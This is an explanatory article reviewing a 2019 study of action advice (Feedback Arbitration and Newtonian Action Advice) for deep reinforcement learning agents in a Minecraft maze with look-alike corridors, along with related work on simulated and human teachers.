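# Spencer Frazier and Mark Riedl on action advice for reinforcement learning in Minecraft

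## Before 2019: learning by trial and error, and two ways to take advice

In August 2019 Spencer Frazier and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology posted *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*. The paper also appeared that year in the proceedings of AIIDE, a conference on artificial intelligence in games. Frazier and Riedl asked whether a teacher who tells a learning program what to do next can help it through a Minecraft maze whose parts look alike.

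### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over an episode. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success or at a step limit. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017), for instance, Lin, Harrison and colleagues subtracted 1 point for every step their agent took in a maze and gave it 100 for picking up an object, so the best policy was to take the shortest route to the object.

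The trouble with such a scheme is that the 100 points arrive at the very end, and every step on the way there looks like a small loss. Q-learning deals with the delay by keeping a Q-value for each pairing of a situation and an action: an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. After each step the agent corrects one Q-value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

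Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, r is the reward received, and s′ is the situation that follows. The "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better one that includes the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

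For example, let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 (the default values in the sample code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)). Suppose all Q-values start at zero, and the agent happens to reach the object by walking forward from the square next to it. The episode ends there, so there is no next situation to look up, and the Q-value for "forward" on that square becomes 0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10. In the next episode the agent walks onto that square from one square further back and loses 1 point. The better-informed estimate is now −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and the Q-value for "forward" on the earlier square rises from 0 to 0.89. Over many episodes the value of the goal spreads backwards along the route until it reaches the start.

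An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would tend to settle on the first route that worked. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training often starts with ε at or near 1 and lowers it to a small value as the Q-values improve. Q-learning provably converges on the correct values if they are stored in a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action, and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

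Such a table works for a board of a few hundred squares, but not for a video game seen through the screen. The agent might never see exactly the same image twice, and what it learned about one image would not carry over to the next. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It takes the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each possible action. Training reduces the network's loss, the squared difference between the Q-value it predicted and the better-informed estimate from the update above. Using the same design for all seven Atari games they tried, Mnih and colleagues beat every earlier learning method on six and an expert human player on three.

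The Q-learning update uses only what happened after an action, regardless of who or what chose it. An agent can therefore learn from random moves, old moves replayed from memory, or moves a teacher suggested.

### Places that look alike

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different places look nearly identical to an agent but call for different actions. Whitehead and Ballard named the problem in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) and showed that it destabilizes reinforcement learning. A better network does not remove it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward. Whether the robot should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, which it cannot tell from what it sees.

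A hedge corridor in a maze causes the same difficulty. An agent halfway along a path between two tall green hedges sees two walls of leaves running into the distance, whether it faces the exit and should walk forward or faces the entrance and should turn around. If the images match, the network has to give both the same Q-values. Suppose "forward" is really worth 80 when the agent faces the exit and 20 when it faces the entrance, and each happens equally often. The estimate that minimizes the squared error is 50, which is wrong in both cases. Further training on single images won't enable the network to distinguish the two situations.

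Frazier and Riedl use a slightly looser definition, which requires only that many states share nearly identical visual features. But similar-looking states cause confusion only when they require different actions. A corridor in which "forward" was right from every position and angle would cause none, however monotonous it looked. Frazier and Riedl note that the missing information often exists outside the picture, for example in how long the agent has been walking straight. Minecraft suits the study of this problem because the game builds everything from repeating blocks, and an agent standing close to a wall sees a texture that recurs all over the map.

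The obvious remedy is to give the agent some memory, as the Atari work did modestly by stacking four frames, but the problem persists. Osterberg, Wang and Schwager (2026), in *UniMem*, define aliasing for robot arms as near-identical observations that require different actions depending on what came before. In their simplest test, a simulated arm must pick up a box and put it down once. The existing control model they tested could not reliably distinguish lifting the box from lowering it and succeeded 52 percent of the time. With a memory of past events added, it succeeded 100 percent of the time.

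### Demonstration, critique and advice

A person watching the agent in the corridor usually knows which way it should go. Frazier and Riedl distinguish several ways to pass on that knowledge. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent learns from the record. This carries a lot of information, but someone has to be able to perform the task in a form the agent can use and take the time to record it. In a critique, the person tells the agent whether what it just did was good or bad. With action advice, the person tells the agent what to do next, such as "move left".

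*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a teacher can critique an agent without knowing the solution, as long as they can recognize a good result. To give advice, the teacher has to know how to reach that result, but advice also conveys more information. Suppose an agent with four possible actions is about to take a wrong one. Advice such as "turn around" identifies the right action before the agent makes the mistake, while critique such as "bad" comes afterward and rules out only one action, leaving three.

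Terminology varies among authors. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) uses "advice" to cover both instructions and feedback. It distinguishes corrective feedback, which implies that the last action was wrong and supplies a better one. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted them along nine dimensions. They say that fine-tuning language models, the best-known current use of human feedback, relies mostly on a narrow form in which people compare two outputs and pick the better one.

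An agent can treat feedback as extra reward, but Lin and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. The agent may never learn from the teacher if the environment's rewards are much larger than the teacher's, and the teacher's rewards can outweigh those for the task if they are larger. Silence is also a problem when the agent loses a point for every ordinary step, because counting silence as zero makes it look like mild praise. The alternative is policy shaping, in which feedback changes which actions the agent picks and leaves the reward alone. (Policy Shaping is also the name of a particular 2013 algorithm that learns from critique.) Both of the methods that Frazier and Riedl adapted are forms of policy shaping in the general sense.

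### Feedback Arbitration

Lin and colleagues, including Riedl, published the older of the two methods in 2017. The name Feedback Arbitration comes from the 2019 paper; Lin and colleagues wrote only of an "arbiter", a small program that sits between the deep Q-network and the agent's controls. At each step, the arbiter uses probabilistic checks to select a random action, the teacher's action or the network's.

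The agent runs the exploration check first. If the check passes, the agent makes a random move without consulting anyone. The probability of passing is 1 until episode 600, then falls exponentially to 0.01 at episode 2,000 and stays there. At episode 1,300, halfway through the decline, it is 0.1.

If the agent does not explore, the arbiter runs the confidence check. Its probability of passing is

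p = −1 / (ln √(l / l_max) − 1)

where l is the network's loss and l_max the highest loss so far. The name invites a misreading, because passing this check leads towards the teacher. A high p means low confidence in the network. When the loss stands at its record high, l / l_max is 1, the logarithm is 0, and p = 1. When the loss has fallen to a hundredth of the record, p is about 0.30. At a ten-thousandth it is about 0.18, and even at a millionth it is still about 0.13. So the agent's reliance on advice drops quickly at the start and then tails off very slowly.

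Loss is a rough stand-in for confidence. It measures how far the network's predictions are from their targets, but those targets come partly from the network's own estimates, so a network can be consistently wrong and still have a small loss. A single spike in the loss early in training also raises l_max permanently, which makes the agent look more confident from then on. Finally, Lin and colleagues define l as the loss of the network, without reference to the image in front of the agent, so an agent that had mastered most of a maze but was still lost in one corridor would look fairly confident there too.

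The consensus check guards against a bad teacher. It keeps a running probability that rises when the network's preferred action matches the advice and falls when it does not. A match multiplies the probability by 1.004 and a mismatch by 0.998, and a further factor (1.001 below one half, 0.999 above it) moves it back towards one half. From a starting value of 1, it would take about 230 mismatches in a row to bring the probability down to one half. The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the old probability after each match, which would give probabilities above 1; Lin and colleagues probably meant the smaller.

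In Lin and colleagues' pseudocode, the arbiter asks for advice only if the exploration check fails and the other two pass. Otherwise the network chooses the action. The chance of asking on any one step is therefore the product of the probabilities of those three outcomes. At episode 1,300, with the loss at a hundredth of its peak and a consensus probability of 0.8, it is 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.8, or about 22 percent. When the arbiter does ask, an intermediary program asks the teacher whether each possible action would be good or bad at that point, then picks at random among the good ones. The advice applies only to that step, and the whole procedure repeats at the next.

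Lin and colleagues tried this in a Minecraft clone with a synthetic oracle, a program that knows the map and gives advice in place of a human teacher. With an accurate oracle, the agent reached the best policy on their hard map sooner than the same deep Q-network agent trained without advice. On the easy map, where the route was simple to find unaided, advice made no difference. The consensus check slightly lowered performance when the oracle was accurate. This is not surprising, because the check cannot distinguish disagreement caused by an unreliable teacher from disagreement caused by a network that has not learned anything yet, which is more often the cause early in training. Frazier and Riedl left the check out in 2019.

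### Newtonian Action Advice

Samantha Krening, also at Georgia Tech, started from what human teachers expect. The agent in *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) was meant to respond to instructions the way people expect objects to respond to a push. Just as an object keeps moving until friction stops it, an agent told to go right should keep going right for a while. The full conference version (Krening and Feigh, 2019) has the same title and gives the algorithm in 26 lines.

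At each time step the agent listens for advice. If some arrives, the agent does two things with it: it makes the advice its current instruction, and it writes it into a dictionary under the state it is in, in effect "on this square, go right". It then chooses an action by working down a short list:

1. If an instruction is in force, follow it and add one to a counter. If the dictionary has no entry for the present state, store the instruction there too. Once the counter reaches S, the persistence length, the instruction lapses.
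2. If no instruction is in force but the dictionary has an entry for this state, follow the entry.
3. Otherwise, leave the choice to the underlying learning algorithm.

The agent takes the action, collects its reward and updates its Q-values as usual, whichever line of the list the action came from. The underlying learner was Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value rather than a single number. Krening and Feigh note that another algorithm could replace it.

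Advice overrides the agent's own choice immediately, without checking confidence in either one. Frazier and Riedl describe the original agent as weighing advice against confidence in its own Q-values, but the published algorithm has no such step. Advice also remains in effect after its S steps. While an instruction is in force, each unmarked square the agent crosses is marked with it, and the agent follows it on every later visit unless the teacher gives new advice on that square. Krening and Feigh considered having the agent follow stored advice only some of the time, to encourage exploration, but decided against it because people get frustrated when an agent seems to ignore them.

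In the pseudocode, new advice replaces the current instruction but does not reset the counter, so a correction that arrives three steps into a five-step instruction lasts only two steps. If the agent crosses a square with an older entry while following a newer instruction, it keeps following the newer one and leaves the old entry unchanged.

Krening and Feigh suggest choosing S by starting from how often a person would want to speak. They multiply the desired time between instructions, two to eight seconds, by the number of steps the environment runs per second. If the environment runs two steps a second, a teacher who wants to speak every three seconds needs S = 6. A large S corresponds to low friction. Frazier and Riedl later used "friction" for the number of steps itself, so in their usage a larger number means more friction.

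Persistence reduced the amount of advice needed in a game called Radiation World, in which the agent must carry an injured person to an exit. With S = 5, an oracle that gave only two instructions, "down" and then "right", got the agent to the exit in ten steps in every episode, including the first. With S = 1, the same route would have taken ten instructions. Persistence can also hurt performance. When the oracle had advice for every square but offered it on a random 20 percent of steps, the S = 5 agent did better than the S = 1 agent at first and worse later. It had carried instructions onto squares next to walls, stored them there, and kept walking into the walls until the oracle happened to give advice on the right square. Krening and Feigh attribute this to the oracle, reasoning that a person would have stepped in at once. That is plausible, but it makes the method dependent on a teacher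 who keeps watching.

### From a table to a picture

Every part of Newtonian Action Advice that uses memory requires the agent to identify its exact state. In Radiation World it can, because the state is a position on a grid. An agent that receives only images has no such position to use, and using the image itself as the dictionary key fails in two opposite ways.

The same place can produce different images. In the 2017 Minecraft clone, Lin and colleagues turned the agent's view by up to two degrees at random after each action. A person would barely notice, but the pixels change, so a lookup would find neither the Q-values nor the advice stored under the old image. An 84 by 84 image with 256 shades of grey can also take about 10^17,000 forms, far too many to store in a table. Another problem is that different places can produce the same image. In the hedge corridor, advice to turn around,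 stored while the agent faced the entrance, would also be retrieved when it faced the exit. Treating similar images as the same state fixes the first problem but makes this kind of mix-up more likely.

A deep Q-network can supply the Q-values, since it generalizes from one picture to similar ones, but it has no equivalent of the advice dictionary. The persistence counter is the part of Krening's method that Frazier and Riedl carried over to Minecraft. It counts steps and doesn't depend on the agent's location, so it works as well in a corridor of identical hedges as on a grid.

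## 2019: the Minecraft experiment

### The map and the rewards

Frazier and Riedl built a 20 by 20 Minecraft level with high walls around it and a hedge corridor through the middle. Three coloured buildings and a stationary character serve as landmarks, but other places are hard to tell apart because one half of the map mirrors the other, the centre looks the same from every compass direction, and most surfaces share repeating textures. The agent has to reach the character on the far side, as players do in many role-playing games to deliver an item or receive a quest.

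Other experimenters had often made such maps easier by adding coloured walls or markers. Lin and colleagues, for instance, placed pillars in theirs so that the views would differ slightly. Frazier and Riedl considered these aids artificial and wanted a map that would confuse an agent, at least in places.

The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or turn around. It loses 0.5 points for each action and earns 15,000 for reaching the character. It also earns a bonus of 1,500 at the entrance of the hedge corridor and another 1,500 at its exit.

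Discounting quickly shrinks the 15,000-point reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward loses 5 percent of its value for every step between it and the agent. The goal reward is worth about 5,400 points from twenty steps away, 15,000 × 0.95^60, or about 690, from sixty, and only about 90 from a hundred. A 1,500-point bonus ten steps ahead is worth about 900, more than the goal at sixty steps. The penalty per action hardly matters by comparison, since an agent sixty steps from the goal loses 0.5 points directly from one wasted step and about 35 through discounting.

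A direct crossing probably takes well under sixty actions. In Project Malmo, Microsoft's interface for connecting learning programs to Minecraft, the discrete "move" command moves the agent one block, and the map is only 20 blocks wide. But an untrained agent does not cross directly, and a few wrong turns can put it sixty or more actions from the goal.

Frazier and Riedl do not say whether an agent can receive each bonus more than once per episode. Malmo has an optional "oneshot" setting for rewards tied to a position, and they probably used it or something equivalent. Otherwise an agent could step on and off the line at the corridor entrance and collect 1,500 points every four actions.

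### The network

All the agents, including the baseline, use the same deep Q-network. Its input is the 50 most recent frames in greyscale, compared with four frames for the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues. Four convolutional layers each slide 3-by-3-pixel filters across the image and register where each filter's pattern appears. After each layer, a pooling step shrinks the image by keeping only the strongest response in every small patch. The final layers output one number for each of the four actions. Frazier and Riedl call these numbers a probability distribution, although they treat them as Q-values in the rest of their description.

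They trained the network on a logarithmic error, which depends on the ratio of the predicted value to the target rather than their difference. A 10 percent error therefore counts about the same whether the true value is 700 or 15,000. This suits a task where values fall steeply with distance from the goal.

Greyscale saves computer memory, but it removes some of the few clues on the map, since two buildings of different colours and similar brightness become hard to tell apart. The long run of frames can help the network work out which way the agent is facing, though it has to learn to use them. If the game supplies one frame per action, the input covers the last 50 actions, so an agent that walks straight into the corridor still has the entrance in its input while it is between the hedges. An agent that has spent more than 50 actions in the corridor no longer has that information.

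### Changes to Feedback Arbitration

The Feedback Arbitration agent still begins each step with the exploration check and sometimes acts at random. Frazier and Riedl dropped the consensus check, which measured the teacher's reliability, to concentrate on perceptual aliasing. The oracle now offers advice only occasionally, and each piece stays in a queue until the agent uses it or it expires.

The confidence check remains, with the same formula but two alterations. In the 2017 version the result was a probability: the agent turned to the teacher with probability p. In 2019 the result, now called the relative cost, is compared with a fixed threshold. If it is 0.25 or less, the agent follows its own network. If it is higher, the agent looks in the queue for advice. The formula is

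relative cost = −1 / (ln √(L_min / L_max) − 1)

where L_max is the highest loss so far and L_min is the smallest loss among the four actions in the present state. Some copies of the paper, including the Frazier and Riedl preprint, print the final "− 1" under the root sign. That cannot be right, because L_min / L_max is never more than 1, so the root would be of zero or a negative number. Lin and colleagues print the "− 1" outside the root, and the calculation here follows them.

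Writing x for L_min / L_max, the agent trusts its network when

1 / (1 − ½ ln x) ≤ 0.25

This requires 1 − ½ ln x to be at least 4, so ln x can be at most −6, and x at most e^−6, or about 0.0025. The agent ignores advice only when its smallest loss is below about 0.25 percent of the highest loss it has ever recorded. (That the threshold is 0.25 and the answer 0.25 percent is a coincidence.)

This standard is demanding, and it replaces a gradual decline with an abrupt cutoff. Leaving the other checks aside, if the loss were 1 percent of its record, the 2017 agent would ask its teacher on about 30 percent of steps, while the 2019 agent would look for advice on every step. At 0.1 percent, the 2017 agent would still ask on about 22 percent of steps, but the 2019 agent would never look for advice.

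Frazier and Riedl also change the numerator, replacing the network's overall loss, which Lin and colleagues used, with losses for the agent's current state. The agent can then be confident beside a coloured building and unsure in the corridor, which suits a map where only some areas are aliased. They do not explain how the agent obtains a loss for actions it has not taken. Because they use the smallest of the four losses, a single well-predicted action, even a bad one, is enough to make the agent confident.

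### Changes to Newtonian Action Advice

The Newtonian agent in Minecraft uses the same arbitration as the Feedback Arbitration agent and adds persistence. An instruction therefore takes effect only if the agent's confidence is low, whereas in Krening's original algorithm it took effect at once, whatever the agent had learned. The Minecraft agent also stores no advice for later visits. Frazier and Riedl mention leaving out a function that discounted advice as it aged, but Krening's published algorithm has only a step counter.

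Persistence caused a problem with turning, because repeating "turn right" in Minecraft makes the agent spin on the spot, whereas repeating "right" on a grid moves it steadily to the right. Frazier and Riedl therefore had the oracle give this agent compass directions. The agent turns to face the given direction if necessary, then walks forward for the number of steps set by the persistence length. They set this length to 2, which they called very conservative; Krening had mostly used 5.

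For example, an agent facing south that receives the instruction "east" turns left and walks forward twice, so one instruction determines three actions, or two if the agent is already facing east. Under Feedback Arbitration, one piece of advice determines only one action. Two agents that receive the same number of instructions therefore receive different amounts of guidance.

### The oracle and the training runs

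Frazier and Riedl wanted to know how the methods would cope with a teacher who is tired, distracted or confused. They used a synthetic oracle because it is hard to have people give wrong advice exactly half the time over hundreds of episodes. The oracle gives advice about 5 percent or about 1 percent of the time, and its accuracy is 100 percent or 50 percent. They chose these four conditions to be extreme so that any differences would be easy to see.

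An oracle with lowered accuracy replaces some of its advice with random advice. If "50 percent" means that half the advice is random, and the random advice can be any of four options, a quarter of the random advice is right by chance, so the oracle is right about 63 percent of the time.

Frazier and Riedl trained each agent for at least 250 episodes in each condition and repeated this for at least five sessions per technique. An episode ended when the agent reached the character or had taken 1,000 actions, including turns. The baseline agent struggled to converge under that limit in early tests, so they raised its limit to 1,500. The higher limit favoured the baseline by allowing it more experience per episode, so it cannot explain why the advised agents did better.

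### Scores and learning curves

Frazier and Riedl measured performance by the score, the total undiscounted reward in an episode. Assuming an agent can earn each bonus only once, an advised agent that never reaches the corridor scores −500. One that reaches only the entrance scores 1,000, and one that gets through the corridor but misses the character scores 2,500. An agent that succeeds on its 60th action scores 17,970, and one that succeeds on its 1,000th scores 17,500. The score therefore depends heavily on whether an agent reaches the character and very little on how directly it gets there. An average score of 9,000 would most likely mean that about half the runs succeeded, rather than that all of them did moderately well.

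The Newtonian agent converged fastest, followed by the Feedback Arbitration agent. The baseline agent came last and was still performing poorly after hundreds of episodes. Frazier and Riedl plotted both the best score across training runs and the mean, each as a moving average over ten episodes. The best score shows what a method can achieve in a lucky run, while the mean is more informative about reliability. Reliability was also the baseline's weakness in 2017, when Lin and colleagues found that their unadvised agent sometimes learned a good policy but often ran out of time first. The 2019 curves pool all four oracle conditions, so the advised agents' results include runs with rare and unreliable advice.

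Frazier and Riedl suggest that the Newtonian agent learned faster because the method builds in the intuition that human teachers intend their advice to hold until they say otherwise. That may be a good reason to expect the method to suit people, but the teacher in this experiment was a program. A simpler explanation is that each instruction governed two or three actions instead of one.

### How often, and how accurate

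Agents did better when advice was accurate, and also when it was frequent. The Newtonian agent clearly outperformed Feedback Arbitration when advice was both frequent and accurate. Frazier and Riedl conclude that even significantly inaccurate advice is better than none.

This last finding is the most surprising, because Lin and colleagues had found that an oracle with 50 percent accuracy did not improve their agent over the baseline. The difference may come from the kind of question the oracle answered. In 2017 it judged each possible action as good or bad, so 50 percent accuracy was no better than chance. In 2019 it had four options, and a random guess would be right only a quarter of the time, so an oracle that was right half the time was still informative.

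Wrong advice also does limited damage in this set-up. The agent loses 0.5 points for each of the few actions it takes on that advice, and the network can still learn from the result. Walls are less dangerous than they were for Krening's agent, because the Minecraft agent drops an instruction after two forward steps instead of storing it.

### The rotated map

Frazier and Riedl also tested whether the agents had memorized the map. They trained agents for 250 episodes, long enough for both advised agents to converge, then rotated the map by 90 degrees and continued training. The Newtonian agent converged again in fewer than 40 episodes. Frazier and Riedl take this as evidence that the visual filters in its network were general enough to transfer.

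The test is mild because the agent sees the world in first person and its actions are relative to the direction it faces. If its start position and heading had rotated with the map, a perfect rotated copy would have looked the same to it, and it would have had nothing to relearn.

Minecraft draws some faces of a block dimmer than others depending on the direction they face, according to Mojang's *Blocks are rendered brighter on Z axis (north-south) than X axis (east-west)*, a bug report that the company closed as "Works As Intended". The report concerns a later version of the game, but if the same shading applied in 2019, the rotation would have swapped light and dark walls in the greyscale images. That could account for some of the relearning, in which case the agent had to adjust more to different brightness than to a different maze.

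### Where the agents spent their time

The learning curves show that advice helped, but not where on the map. To find out where, Frazier and Riedl counted how often each agent visited each location during training and drew the counts as heatmaps.

The baseline agent spent most of its time near the start and in the first half of the hedge corridor, often following the hedges. The Feedback Arbitration agent showed a similar pattern, although it eventually converged. The Newtonian agent spread its visits much more evenly along the corridor, spending far less time against walls and more time near the goal. Frazier and Riedl compared the two advised agents directly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and mapped the places the Newtonian agent was more likely to visit.

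The Newtonian agent's more even heatmap fits Frazier and Riedl's hypothesis that persistent advice helps most where places look alike. But the map would probably look much the same if the agent had simply learned faster everywhere. An agent that learns the route sooner spends more of its training walking straight through the corridor to the goal, which makes its heatmap more even.

Frazier and Riedl suspect that the Feedback Arbitration agent spent so much time along the walls because it became highly confident there and stopped consulting the oracle. The confidence formula makes this plausible. Each step along a wall leads to another view of the same blocks and another half-point penalty, which the network can predict accurately, so its loss is small. Once the loss falls below the threshold, the agent ignores any advice to move away, even though it is making no progress. Frazier and Riedl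 did not report confidence at different places on the map, so this remains a hypothesis.

### The oracle as a memory aid

Frazier and Riedl's broader explanation is that the oracle is "acting as a memory aide" until the agent's own policy has overcome the confusion of seeing nearly the same picture for many steps in a row. To get through the corridor, the agent has to learn that this repetition is fine. If it decides afresh from each picture, it may turn around halfway or drift into a hedge.

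An instruction such as "east" gives the agent the direction of the goal, which the picture does not show. With persistence, the agent follows that advice for two steps without having to work out its direction from the hedges. Two steps will not usually take it out of the corridor, but they make it more likely to reach the exit and the 1,500 points there. Once it has reached the exit, Q-learning can begin to pass the exit's value back along the corridor.

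The aid has to be temporary if the agent is to manage without a teacher. The 50 frames show the recent past, so each successful crossing gives the network an example of what the frames look like when the agent is heading the right way. From these examples, the network can gradually learn to tell the two directions apart by itself.

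## 2019 to 2026: how far the findings hold

Frazier and Riedl compared two advised agents that differed in more than one way, tested them on a single map, and used a program as the teacher. Each choice limits what can be concluded from their results. Later experiments, including one they helped run with human teachers, address some of these limits.

### Persistence or better instructions?

Frazier and Riedl conclude that the Newtonian agent used advice more effectively because it assumed that an instruction stayed valid for two steps. But the Newtonian agent also received compass directions, while the Feedback Arbitration agent received commands such as "turn left".

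This probably mattered, because advice can wait in the queue before the agent uses it. Suppose the oracle tells an agent facing south to turn left, towards a goal in the east. If the agent turns east on its own before consulting the queue, the old command sends it north, whereas the instruction "east" would still be right. Frazier and Riedl do not say how long advice stays in the queue, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. Testing a Newtonian agent with a persistence length of 1 would have shown how much the second step contributed, but they report only a length of 2.

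When advice was frequent, the Newtonian agent used an average of 73 pieces per episode and the Feedback Arbitration agent used 76, which was not a significant difference. The Newtonian agent did clearly better when that advice was also accurate, so it got more out of each piece. But each piece determined two or three of its actions, so advice decided roughly 150 to 220 of its actions per episode, compared with 76 for the Feedback Arbitration agent.

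Across all four oracle conditions, advice use averaged 57 for the Newtonian agent and 42 for Feedback Arbitration. Frazier and Riedl do not give separate figures for rare advice, but they can be calculated from the averages for frequent advice, 73 and 76, if each condition counts equally: 2 × 57 − 73 = 41 for the Newtonian agent and 2 × 42 − 76 = 8 for Feedback Arbitration. By this estimate, the Newtonian agent used about five times as much advice as Feedback Arbitration when advice was rare, which could by itself explain any lead it had there.

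In an episode of 1,000 actions, the longest allowed, an oracle that gives advice on 5 percent of steps would give about 50 pieces of advice, and one that gives it on 1 percent would give about 10. The reported count of 8 fits these rates, but 73, 76 and 41 do not, and Frazier and Riedl do not explain the difference. They may have counted every step on which the Newtonian agent repeated an instruction. That would raise its figures, but it can't explain the 76, since the Feedback Arbitration agent repeats nothing. The oracle may instead have given advice on 5 percent of game frames, with several frames to an action. The ratios above are uncertain because they depend on these counts.

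### Did advice solve the aliasing problem?

Frazier and Riedl tested advice only on a plain map and a rotated copy with the same ambiguities, so their results cannot show whether advice helps specifically with places that look alike (aliasing). Testing that would require a second map with the same layout but distinctive walls. If advice shortened training by 200 episodes on the plain map and only 50 on the distinctive one, the extra 150 would point to aliasing. If it shortened training by 200 on both, advice would be speeding up learning in general.

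The closest comparison is the 2017 experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose maps had pillars to make the views differ. Advice still helped on the harder of the two maps. Lin and colleagues define difficulty by the number and depth of dead ends and by how serious a wrong move is, and they conclude that advice matters more as a map becomes more maze-like. So advice can help in a difficult maze even when landmarks reduce the aliasing. The 2019 map was difficult because it had both a distant goal and repetitive walls, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

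Frazier and Riedl report no error bars or significance tests for their learning curves, which come from at least five training sessions per technique. A successful episode scores at least 15,000 points more than a failed one, so with five sessions, one extra success at a given point in training would raise the mean by at least 3,000 points. Lin and colleagues averaged 20 sessions and still found a very wide spread among their agents that received no advice.

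The gap between the advised agents and the baseline is probably real, since the baseline still performed poorly after hundreds of episodes despite its higher action limit. It is less certain which of the two advised agents performed better.

### When wrong advice helps

Frazier and Riedl found in 2019 that an oracle with 50 percent accuracy was better than no oracle, while Lin and colleagues saw no gain from one in 2017. This is probably because the 2019 oracle had four options and the 2017 oracle had only two, so 50 percent accuracy was further above chance with four.

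A third case comes from Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*. One of their tasks was Cart-Pole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their worst simulated adviser spoke on about 24 percent of steps and was right about 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing between two actions. Agents with this adviser did worse than an agent with none, and many never learned the task. (Nguyen and colleagues blame an accuracy of 23.658 percent, but in their own settings that number is how often the adviser spoke.)

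| Experiment | Oracle chooses between | Stated accuracy | Accuracy of pure guessing | Compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | good or bad | 50% | 50% | about the same |
| Frazier and Riedl | four directions or actions | 50% (62.5% if half is random) | 25% | better |
| Nguyen and colleagues | left or right | 47% | 50% | worse |

The three results are consistent if advice helps when it is more accurate than guessing. The consequences of a mistake probably matter too. A few bad pushes can topple the pole and end the episode, whereas a wrong turn in the maze loses the agent half a point and a little time.

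Random mistakes are also relatively mild because they differ from one visit to the next, whereas a rule that is too general is wrong in the same places every time. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The agent could learn the game well unaided, but when they told it in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder, it got stuck in a loop, climbing down so that it could climb up again.

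The loop arose because their method artificially raised the Q-value of "up" on every ladder, which made being on a ladder look valuable in itself. This would not happen in the 2019 experiment, where advice changed only which action the agent took and the Q-values still came from the game's rewards. The measured harm was also limited. When Golivand and colleagues checked the learned policies against three rules for good play, the agent met all three with the advance advice alone and two when they combined it with extra rewards. Still, tests with an oracle that makes only random errors cannot show how an agent copes with a teacher who is consistently wrong about something.

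### Human teachers

The scale of the 2019 experiment alone was a good reason to use an oracle. If the five sessions covered every condition, the two advised agents went through at least 10,000 episodes, far more than a volunteer could watch.

Krening and Feigh describe what can go wrong with this substitution. They point out that they might have discarded long persistence altogether if they had relied only on the simulation in which their agent kept walking into walls. They doubt that a more elaborate oracle would solve the problem, because individual people teach in contradictory ways, and a program can supply kinds of input that a person would not and doesn't get frustrated when it teaches.

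Krening and Feigh had 24 people, aged 18 to 62, train two agents by voice in Radiation World. One was the Newtonian agent, and the other learned from critique through the Policy Shaping algorithm. Participants found the Newtonian agent less frustrating (p = 0.0046), more intelligent (p = 0.0001) and clearer in how it used their input (p = 0.00001). It also earned more reward (p = 0.0000003) and took less time to train (p = 0.0008). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were alike. The number of instructions people gave did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26). Krening and Feigh call the two numbers "statistically equal", but a non-significant result among 24 people does not establish that.

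Frazier and Riedl cite Krening's work as showing that persistent advice can significantly reduce the mental load on teachers. The work supports this claim only weakly, because the agents it compared differed in the type of feedback as well as in persistence.

A closer test came in 2021 from Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*; Riedl and Feigh were among the co-authors. They asked people new to machine learning to guide agents through Minecraft mazes with the arrow keys. Participants saw the agent's own view and an angled view from above that hid part of the maze. In the first experiment 24 people taught agents in a maze without hazards, and in the second 30 people did so in a maze with water, where falling in ended the attempt with a penalty. Each person trained four agents:

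- one that followed each instruction for one step
- one that followed it for five steps unless interrupted
- one that followed advice only 60 percent of the time
- one that waited two seconds before following it for one step

The one-step agent earned the most reward in both mazes, although only the 60-percent agent differed significantly from the rest. The five-step agent needed the least advice in the maze with water, but not in the one without. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people interrupted it midway to change its direction. Persistence therefore had no clear advantage with human teachers in the kind of world for which Frazier and Riedl recommended it. The comparison is not exact, because advice persisted for five steps instead of two, and people stopped teaching when they were satisfied or fed up, long before reaching hundreds of episodes.

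The participants' comments raise a problem for Feedback Arbitration. When they explained what had frustrated them, 67 percent in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second mentioned whether the agent followed their advice. A Feedback Arbitration agent ignores advice whenever it is confident in its own network. A teacher who cannot see that confidence would probably find it much like the 60-percent agent, which participants rated worst. The 2019 oracle also gave advice at a constant rate, while people in the first experiment gave less advice to most of the agents they met later in the session, a sign of fatigue or boredom.

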